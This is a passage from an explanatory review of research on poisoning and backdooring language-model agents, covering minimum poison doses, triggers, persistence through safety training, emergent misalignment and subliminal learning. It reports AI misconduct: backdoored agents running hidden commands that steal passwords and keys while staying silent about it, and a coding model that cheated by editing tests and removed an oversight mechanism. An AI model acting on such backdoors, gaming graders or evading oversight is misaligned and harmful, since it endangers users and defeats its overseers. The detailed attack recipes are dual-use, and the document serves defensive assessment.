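Until recently, researchers usually expressed the dose of poison as a share of the training data. That made larger models look safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it to reach the same share. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the text would need to plant 12 million tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one.

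In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive later training. They fine-tuned models to have backdoors and then gave them ordinary safety training, which often failed to remove the backdoors. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that these backdoors were added after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that an outsider who can only post text on the web could create one.

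Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied Poison Fountain) tested what that outsider could do. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. One backdoor made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its private instructions, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and taught the model to favour a product or assert a false claim. The researchers then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

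Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and in some models it worked on every triggered prompt. Safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, but the trigger still made those models behave oddly and often incoherently. When the researchers lowered the dose of the gibberish attack in tenfold steps, it clearly worked down to 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens.

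Every model in that experiment was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share of poisoned data always meant the same amount. The results therefore could not show whether the share or the amount mattered.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by holding the number fixed while the clean text grew. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each model size and amount of data, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models with each number of poisoned documents,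 for 72 models in all.

The payload was again gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They measured it with perplexity, a score that is low for predictable text and high for random text. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger appeared meant the text had noticeably broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result changed little between the two, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

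One possible explanation is that more clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models can learn a pattern from fewer examples, so the two effects roughly cancel. The experiment changed model size and the amount of text together in most runs, so it does not measure either effect alone. It also tested nothing between 100 documents, which failed, and 250. The true minimum for this payload could be anywhere in that range, and it could differ from model to model.

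The larger reservation is that more complex behaviour may need more poison. A model that writes gibberish only has to stop making sense, whereas an agent with a harmful payload has to produce a working command at the right moment and carry on with its job. Souly and colleagues say they do not know whether complexity raises the amount needed, and they name backdoors in agents as an unresolved question. Their main experiment also stopped after pretraining, so none of the 72 models had the post-training that a commercial model receives.

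### Order, learning rate and clean data

The same researchers ran experiments that needed less compute to see what else affects the amount of poison an attack needs. They took a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

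The number of poisoned examples was a less reliable guide when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. In that case, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate updates, so packing poisoned examples into one batch wastes some of them.

They found much the same in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results:

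success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here β is the number of poisoned examples, n is the size of the training set, and success means that the model complies with a triggered request. Each extra poisoned example multiplies 0.86^β by 0.86, so the exponent soon approaches zero. Any number raised to the power zero is 1, so the success rate levels off near 86% however large the training set is. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% in a set of 1,000, and only about four more in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is not reliable outside the range they tested.

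The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, made a much bigger difference. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The order of the training data mattered too. Poisoned examples worked best when scattered throughout fine-tuning. When the researchers put them all at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly removed their effect. When they put them all at the end, about 100 were enough at a constant learning rate, but the attack did much worse if the learning rate was falling towards zero by then, as it does in many training schedules. An attacker who posts on the web has little control over the order of the data or the learning rate.

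### A backdoor that runs a command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied agents, a case that was still open. They planted a payload that the agent would run as a terminal command. At a dose of 0.1%, the poison was about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. They followed this with clean post-training, which used more than 140,000 worked examples, 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe replies, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

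One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. The poisoned documents also came in two forms. Some stated a rule in ordinary prose, as though describing how a system works, and others showed the behaviour in an invented conversation between a user and an assistant.

The table gives the attack success rate per task after all training. An attack on a task counts as successful if at least one of 32 runs produces a payload. Each figure is the average for three separately trained models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

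| Parameters | File path, stated rule | File path, demonstration | Rare string, stated rule | Rare string, demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.3% (0.0–0.9) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) |

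Most of the clean training did not reduce the attack rate. For the largest models with the file-path trigger and stated rules, the rate over 32 runs was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Counted per individual run, the 92.7% becomes 50.9%. Another model judged that 98.5% of a sample of the payloads produced by the file-path trigger would have worked if someone had pasted them into a terminal.

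Two control experiments support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the payload, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models given the rare-string tasks without the rare string produced the payload in at most 0.06% of runs. Ordinary test scores did not reveal the poisoning at any of the three sizes.

### Why stated rules outlasted demonstrations

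Demonstrations did not work better, even though they show the model exactly what the attacker wants it to do. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is a weakness, because a demonstration teaches a way of replying in a conversation, and post-training then supplies well over 100,000 clean conversations that teach better ways. These may overwrite the planted habit.

A stated rule works more like a fact. The file agent's clean training never mentions the folders in the planted rule or contradicts the rule's claims about them, so the agent retains the false information and can still act on it.

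This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it directly. The stated rules appeared in 50 styles of document, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, so greater variety may explain some of the difference. The demonstrations were also at a disadvantage because the attacker did not know which conversation format the finished agent would use, and none of the planted conversations matched it.

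The result is discouraging for developers either way. A filter can search for text laid out like a conversation with an assistant, but prose that resembles a changelog or a forum answer is much harder to pick out.

### Why the file path beat the rare string

With stated rules and the largest models, the file path worked on 92.7% of tasks and the rare string on 10.5%, partly because the models learned a general pattern. Hu and colleagues tested them on 982 paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

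The two tests also used different tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is plausible, so the payload fitted the request. The rare string appeared in unrelated work, such as checking when files had last changed, and the researchers had removed any task that involved downloading or installing. The agent therefore had to abandon its task to produce the payload. Moving the rare string to a random place in the request made little difference (the rate was 12.5%), so its position does not explain the gap.

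The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of the task. The researchers also ran the rare-string tasks without their trigger, but they don't describe running the set-up requests with only the company's name removed. Set-up requests in general could therefore account for some of the 92.7%. The clean-prompt tests make it unlikely that the behaviour is widespread without the trigger, but those tests used other kinds of terminal request.

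Even if this question remains unsettled, the file path is dangerous in practice because the victim's own request supplies the trigger. Filtering such paths out of the agent's input would make the agent useless for that work.

### Smaller doses of the same poison

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poisoned data, using stated rules throughout. The table again shows the success rate per task over 32 runs, after all the training. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

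| Parameters and training text | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.0% | Not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
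| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five attempts with 250 documents failed, including one at the largest size with the more effective trigger. This does not contradict the gibberish result, because the payload was harder and the models had been through post-training. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain roughly 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

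The column for 50,000 documents is harder to explain. The same number of documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, so the count alone does not predict the outcome. The share doesn't predict it either, because the middle model had the highest rate with a share of 0.025%, while the smallest had 0.07% and the largest 0.01%. The 20.8% is also more than twice the best result from the three models of the same size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens of text. With one model per setting, chance in training could account for much of this.

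The 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents has attracted attention because the poison made up only 0.0005% of its training text. With the trigger present, the payload appeared at least once on 1.4% of tasks. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real. But it was weak, and the payload appeared in only about 0.07% of individual runs. Whether 2,500 documents are enough therefore depends on how reliably the backdoor has to work.

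### A dose experiment in fine-tuning

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with far more control, who fine-tunes a backdoor into an open model, publishes it as a capable agent, and waits for people to download it. The backdoor stays inactive until the date in the agent's instructions reaches a chosen year. From then on, the agent does what the user asked but also runs a command that sends the user's passwords and keys to an outside server.

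The researchers used a language model to generate about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work. Each conversation appeared twice in the training data, once with an earlier date and nothing added, and once with the later date and the extra command. The assistant's later messages were identical in both versions, so they never mentioned the command. The trained model learned not to mention the theft as well as how to carry it out. In tests at temperature zero, it never told the user about the extra command, whereas the original model, shown the same command and result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

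With 3,181 examples of each kind, the backdoor appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, each run once. The false trigger rate was at most 0.6%. These figures held for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and adding reinforcement learning did not make the attack noticeably more reliable.

To find how few poisoned examples are enough, the researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when they made up nearly half the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

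The share of poisoned data was a poor predictor of whether a run installed the backdoor. Of the 48 runs with 25% to 35% poisoned data, 22 installed it, compared with only 6 of the 17 runs with 35% to 45%.

The number of benign examples mattered in a different way. It had little effect on whether the model learned the payload, but a large effect on whether the payload stayed hidden without its trigger:

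| Benign examples | Runs that installed the backdoor | Of those, false trigger rate of 2% or less | Median false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With few benign examples, the model learned to run the extra command regardless of the date. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors had a false trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to teach the model to run the command and enough benign ones to teach it when not to. A developer who mixes a suspect dataset into a larger clean one may help the attacker by supplying those benign examples.

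The figure of 750 applies to this particular set-up. In the τ-Bench experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned trajectories were enough. Their trigger was a distinctive piece of text, whereas a SilentCall model had to tell one year from several others, which may be harder to learn. The models, training settings and payloads also differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. Pallakonda and colleagues trained every model for two passes through its data, so larger sets meant more updates, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of extra benign examples from that of longer training.

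### Chance at training time

Near the minimum dose, the same data sometimes produced a dangerous model and sometimes did not. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, changing only the training seed, a number that determines random choices during training, such as the order of the examples.

| Final training loss | Attack success rate, one run per request |
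|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7% |
| 0.2767 | 99.6% |
| 0.2763 | 88.6% |
| 0.2809 | 23.1% |

The training loss measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, and developers use it to check whether training is going well. The four values lie within 0.007 of each other, too close for developers to tell from them that one model had largely failed to learn the backdoor and two had learned it almost perfectly. This is probably because the loss averages over everything the assistant should write, and the payload is one command among many.

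Unlike the sampling described earlier, this kind of chance determines which model training produces. Once training ends, rerunning the 99.7% model under the same test conditions will give 99.7% again. The tests used temperature zero, so the other model's 23.1% means that the payload appeared on about a quarter of the different requests, not that each request had a one-in-four chance of producing it.

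Hu and colleagues' models varied in the same way. With 1.7 billion parameters, the file-path trigger and stated rules, the three seeds gave success rates between 24.4% and 83.5% over 32 runs. At 4 billion parameters, the three models' rates ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% straight after pretraining, but all three exceeded 80% after clean fine-tuning. A test done before the fine-tuning would have passed at least one model that later became dangerous.

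A failed attempt to reproduce an attack is therefore weak evidence if the researcher trained only one model. Even four models leave much uncertainty. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to give a probability of installation for any single dose, because two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true probability between about 7% and 93%.

### Putting count and share together

The table sets the main results side by side. The doses are not equivalent, because each study defined success differently.

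| Study | Stage and payload | Dose that failed or nearly failed | Dose that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, gibberish, tested after post-training | No clear effect at 0.0001% of tokens | 0.001%, about a million tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, gibberish, no post-training | 100 documents | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, switch of language | Fewer than about 50 examples | 50 to 90 examples |
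| Boisvert and colleagues | Fine-tuning, leak of customer data | 80 trajectories | 100 trajectories |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, theft of passwords and keys | Fewer than 750 examples | Often from about 1,000 examples |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, terminal command, tested after post-training | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents, with stated rules and a file path |

Some of the disagreement comes from the use of different units. In both gibberish studies, somewhere between several hundred thousand and a million tokens was enough, but the results look far apart because one study reports a percentage and the other a number of documents.

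The number of poisoned examples is a better guide to whether a model learns a simple backdoor than their share of the training data. Adding clean text that never contains the trigger lowers that share, but does little to make the model unlearn the trigger's meaning because the text doesn't contradict it. A large, mostly clean training set therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

The share of poisoned data still helped determine whether the SilentCall backdoor stayed hidden, and a high concentration in each batch made the language-switching poison less efficient. The runs with 50,000 documents show that neither the count nor the share is sufficient when the payload is a command and the model is trained further.

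The distinction greatly affects who could carry out an attack. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 documents into a web collection through comment sections would take about 6,500 posted comments. At the same rate of success, 500,000 documents would take about 13 million. A determined individual could post 6,500 comments, but 13 million would need an organised campaign that somebody might notice. Fine-tuning sets are much more exposed. About 6,700 of Fernhill's public examples have no known author, which is several times the largest fine-tuning dose in the table.

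### When later training removed the backdoor

Ordinary training on clean data has sometimes removed a backdoor and sometimes left it almost intact. The result seems to depend largely on whether the later examples contradict the behaviour that the backdoor triggers.

Souly and colleagues taught models to switch to German after a trigger, then trained them further on German questions with English answers. In the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, while 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the payload, even though they did not contain the trigger. Clean pretraining without such examples weakened the same backdoor slowly, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

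The failure of the harmful-request backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, because safety training largely teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Nothing in the same training discouraged gibberish after a rare string, and that backdoor survived. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on many terminal commands, but on nothing that contradicted the planted rule about certain folders.

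*Sleeper Agents* is the main reason not to rely on this pattern, because its backdoors survived training meant to make the models behave safely. Souly and colleagues report that these backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and that supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models. The tests in which backdoors disappeared mostly used small models or, with GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. A developer who knows or suspects the payload can also train against it deliberately, rather than hope that routine training will remove it.

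### What these results cannot say about frontier models

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that learned to run a planted command had 4 billion. The most capable commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models in all their main experiments. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. They tested only three sizes, too few to establish how the trend continues. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size for only one of their attacks, the one that made models repeat private instructions.

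Developers also train larger models differently. They train many of them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues tested at most double that ratio, and only at their two smallest model sizes. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they train the model on more high-quality text, and nobody knows how that affects a planted rule. Commercial post-training is longer and more varied than the pipelines in these studies. It could remove more backdoors, or it could make the model better at carrying them out, as supervised fine-tuning did for the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

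The payloads were also limited, since each backdoor for an agent produced one fixed command or one fixed kind of leak. A coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into every project would have to learn something more general, and none of these experiments shows how much poison that would take. It would be wrong to tell a customer that 250 documents can take over a frontier agent, or that a frontier agent is safe because 250 documents failed in a model with 4 billion parameters.

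### Questions to ask of a claimed minimum dose

A headline such as "250 documents are enough" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. These questions recover it:

- **What is one unit of poison?** A document may hold 200 tokens or 1,700, and an example may be a whole conversation or a single step. Ask for the number of tokens as well as the count and the share.
- **What did the model have to do?** Gibberish, a change of language and a working command are different achievements, and a result for one is weak evidence about another.
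- **What counted as success?** It could mean a rise in perplexity, a payload in 90% of triggered requests, or one payload in 32 runs. The last can make a rare event look common.
- **When did the researchers measure it?** A result from straight after pretraining may overstate or understate the danger in the finished agent. If clean training followed, ask whether any of it contradicted the payload.
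- **Which lower doses failed, and how many models did the researchers train at each?** Without a failed dose nearby, the figure is only the smallest amount anyone tried. With one model per dose, chance in training may have decided the result.
- **Did the backdoor stay hidden at that dose?** A model that runs the payload on ordinary requests is dangerous, but its owner has a much better chance of noticing.
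- **How closely does the experiment resemble the agent under review?** Compare the size of the model, the amount of clean data, the learning rate and the stage at which the poison entered. For Fernhill's fine-tuning sets, the experiments with tool-using agents are the closest match. For the web text behind its base model, the closest are small models trained from scratch, and the comparison is much looser.

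## Recognising faulty data that nobody planted

A third of Fernhill's public examples come from unknown writers, who may have been careless rather than hostile. Fernhill's agent could still learn from these examples to send a wrong refund or run a wrong command. But nobody chose a trigger for a careless mistake or tried to hide it, so it tends to show up in ordinary work.

### From an innocent mistake to a bad action

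The table follows five kinds of faulty data through Fernhill's support agent, using invented cases.

| Faulty data | What the model learns | What the agent does | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels: staff filed many damaged parcels under "changed mind" | Customers pay to return damaged goods | Charges return postage on broken tools | The mistakes cluster in one category and repeat the same wrong reason |
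| Outdated instructions: old conversations allow refunds of up to £200 without approval, a limit since cut to £50 | The £200 limit still applies | Pays a £150 refund without asking anyone | The action would have been right under an earlier policy |
| Insecure code: public examples paste customers' input straight into database commands | Code is finished once it returns the right answer | Writes an order-lookup script that lets one customer read another's orders | Ordinary tests pass, but a security scan keeps finding the same weakness |
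| Bad method: the teacher agent refunded some orders without looking them up, and they happened to qualify | Looking up the order is optional | Refunds orders that do not qualify | A step is missing from the trajectory, even when the outcome is right |
| Badly chosen reward: practice scores count closed cases | Closing the case is the goal | Closes cases without solving them | The score rises while customers reopen more cases |

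None of these signs proves that the data is at fault. An agent might also skip the order check because its written instructions are unclear. But if it keeps applying the £200 limit, Fernhill can search the agent's training conversations for that figure. Finding it in hundreds of them would be good evidence that the data is the cause.

### Successful recordings of bad methods

Developers often keep a trajectory because it reached the goal, so bad methods can get into the training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The agent's developers had collected 5,016 recordings of software repairs, keeping each one because the repair passed the task's tests. Rajan set aside repairs identical to the reference solution, then ran 873 of the others and their reference solutions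 on a range of inputs.

In 19.4% of cases, the repair and the reference gave different results on an input that the task description mentioned. Many of those differences were harmless, such as a reordered list. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 repairs to be wrong. The figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how strictly one combines that review with a second model's, and no person checked the labels.

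One of the wrong repairs made an exception for the exact item the test checked. Another detected the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. A third removed a login service's check for an encrypted connection, and the tests did not detect the change. In 15 of the harmless cases, the recorded repair followed the task description more closely than the reference did, so grading against the reference would have marked good repairs as bad.

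The audit shows that the tests rewarded bad work. How much of it the agent learned is unknown, because Rajan did not remove the wrong repairs from the recordings and train a model on the rest.

Selecting training data by success can also favour a bad method over a good one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reviewed how a Qwen model behaved on software repair tasks. In 4.32% of trajectories, the agent searched for an existing solution instead of working out the repair. Those trajectories passed 72.34% of the time, 12.35% above the baseline, so if a developer kept only the trajectories that passed, these searches would make up more than 4.32% of the data.

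The agent can find such solutions when developers accidentally leave them in the task. Developers usually build these tasks by rewinding a public project to just before a bug fix. If they rewind the files but leave the project's later history in place, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes, the agent can read the fix in that history.

### A reward that taught an agent to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without completing the intended task. A coding agent might, for example, edit the tests that judge its work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the grader, the program that scores the work, affects this behaviour. OpenAI trained two copies of a model from its o3-mini family on the same kinds of programming task. One copy's grader did not catch changes to the tests, and by the end of training that copy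 tried to cheat about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and tried to cheat close to 0% of the time.

The two copies differed only in the grader, so the grader caused the cheating. This comparison is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious trajectories, and it concerns what the model did to files, not what it wrote in conversation.

The habit also spread to other situations. The cheating copy was more likely than the other copy to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have, and to remove an oversight mechanism that stood in the way of its objective. Both copies scored 0% on the researchers' main test for malicious answers, so an assessor who used only that test would have missed the difference.

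### Package names that do not exist

Coding agents often install packages, bundles of ready-made code from public registries. A model sometimes generates the name of a package that does not exist. If somebody has since registered that name and uploaded malicious code under it, an agent with permission to install packages may run that code.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against two live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. All five models had 104 invented names in common. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least 23 of the suggested names had previously hosted malware that the registries removed. Churilov measured what models wrote and did not let any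 of them install anything, so agents might install such packages at a higher or lower rate. An agent might search the registry first, or try one name after another until something installs.

Some of these names may come from bad data. A model could have read one in a mistaken forum answer, or in an old discussion of a package that a registry has since deleted. It could also have assembled a plausible name from familiar parts without having seen a bad example. The 104 shared names fit either explanation, since the five models probably learned from much of the same web text and the same naming habits. An earlier study of 16 models found that 81% of distinct invented names came from a single model, which looks more like guessing. Churilov did not search any training data, so it is unknown how many of the names came from it. A stronger test would train one model with the suspect documents and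 another without them, as OpenAI did with its two graders.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a test that observes the agent's actions directly. The agent must set up a project that needs a package it cannot legitimately obtain, such as one on a private server. It can make the project's tests pass only by creating a replacement or changing the tests, so the right response is to report that the set-up failed. An agent that fabricates is unsafe for this work, but the test cannot establish whether it learned to do so from its training data.

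### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A model trained on insecure code writes insecure code, and in 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that it may also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code and their answers. Each answer contained an undisclosed security weakness that the user had not asked for. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. These included violent advice and claims that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

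*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two control experiments that helped narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. Security weaknesses alone therefore did not produce it. It seems to have mattered that the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked and without a warning.

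The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Both figures are shares of sampled answers, so a tester who asks each question once may see nothing wrong.

### Replications and limits

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds. The trained models completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. This comparison controls for the general damage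 any fine-tuning can do.

Only two of the 12 models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. Three more showed it with one seed. Similarly, the same dose of poison installed the SilentCall backdoor in some training runs but not others. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code, so the researchers attributed it to training for too long.

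Besides size, the subject of the bad data matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues also found stronger effects from bad advice than from code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every set produced misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

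In most of these experiments, the researchers got the bad answers by telling a language model to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also trained models on mistakes that people had really made, including vulnerable functions from public software projects and poor answers to mathematics questions. Misalignment stayed below 1% in the models that still wrote coherently. They do not rule out an effect from worse human data, but on this evidence, a few thousand ordinary programming mistakes are much more likely to make an agent write insecure code than to make it malicious.

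Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in the pretraining text, that became stronger in every misaligned model they examined. They suggest that bad examples make the model more likely to write as such a character and so to show the character's other habits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation. They found that the closer a question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation, the more misaligned the answers were. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the question as open.

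### Faults that pass through unrelated data

The faults described so far were visible to anyone who looked closely enough at the training data, but Cloud and colleagues found a case where the fault was not, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining replies. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often, although its training examples never mentioned an animal.

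The teacher and student had to come from the same base model. A preference passed between two copies of GPT-4.1, for example, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly alters all its outputs, including the numbers it chooses. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to reproduce those outputs, its parameters move in a similar direction to the teacher's, so it acquires the preference too. Training a model with different starting parameters on the same numbers would move its parameters in a different direction, so the preference would not transfer.

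Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model, but can still occur when they don't. They used small models with 160 million parameters and counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this test, and the median increase in their probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

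The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test left them out. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the student's parameters instead of a small adapter, although Tang and colleagues did see it when training all the parameters of a small model.

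Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a harmful habit of action could pass from teacher to student in the same way as a mostly harmless fondness for wolves. Their agent played chess against a program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces. The researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it nearly always cheated, collected 100,000 lists of numbers from it, and trained three students from the same base model on the lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Students of teachers without the cheating habit did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone did not cause the cheating.

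At each step of that experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which carry far more information than the single token the teacher wrote. Developers do train students this way, but a company that buys a file of another model's text does not receive the probabilities. In the same paper, a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name passed this backdoor to its students through numbers alone. Without the probabilities, the transfer needed 50 times as many examples and reached 17.0% at most.

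The researchers gave all these teachers their traits on purpose, but a developer could pass on an unnoticed fault in the same way. Fernhill should therefore record which base model its teacher agent came from. If Fernhill is fine-tuning that same model, recordings from a teacher known to cheat are not safe to use, even if they look clean.

### How a diffuse fault differs from a backdoor

A diffuse fault raises the chance of an error across ordinary cases, not just when a trigger is present. Tests on ordinary cases can therefore reveal the errors, whereas tests without the trigger found nothing wrong with Hu and colleagues' backdoored models. But the fault is still hard to recognise because all agents make mistakes, and one that gets 5% of refunds wrong instead of 3% may simply look like a slightly weaker agent.

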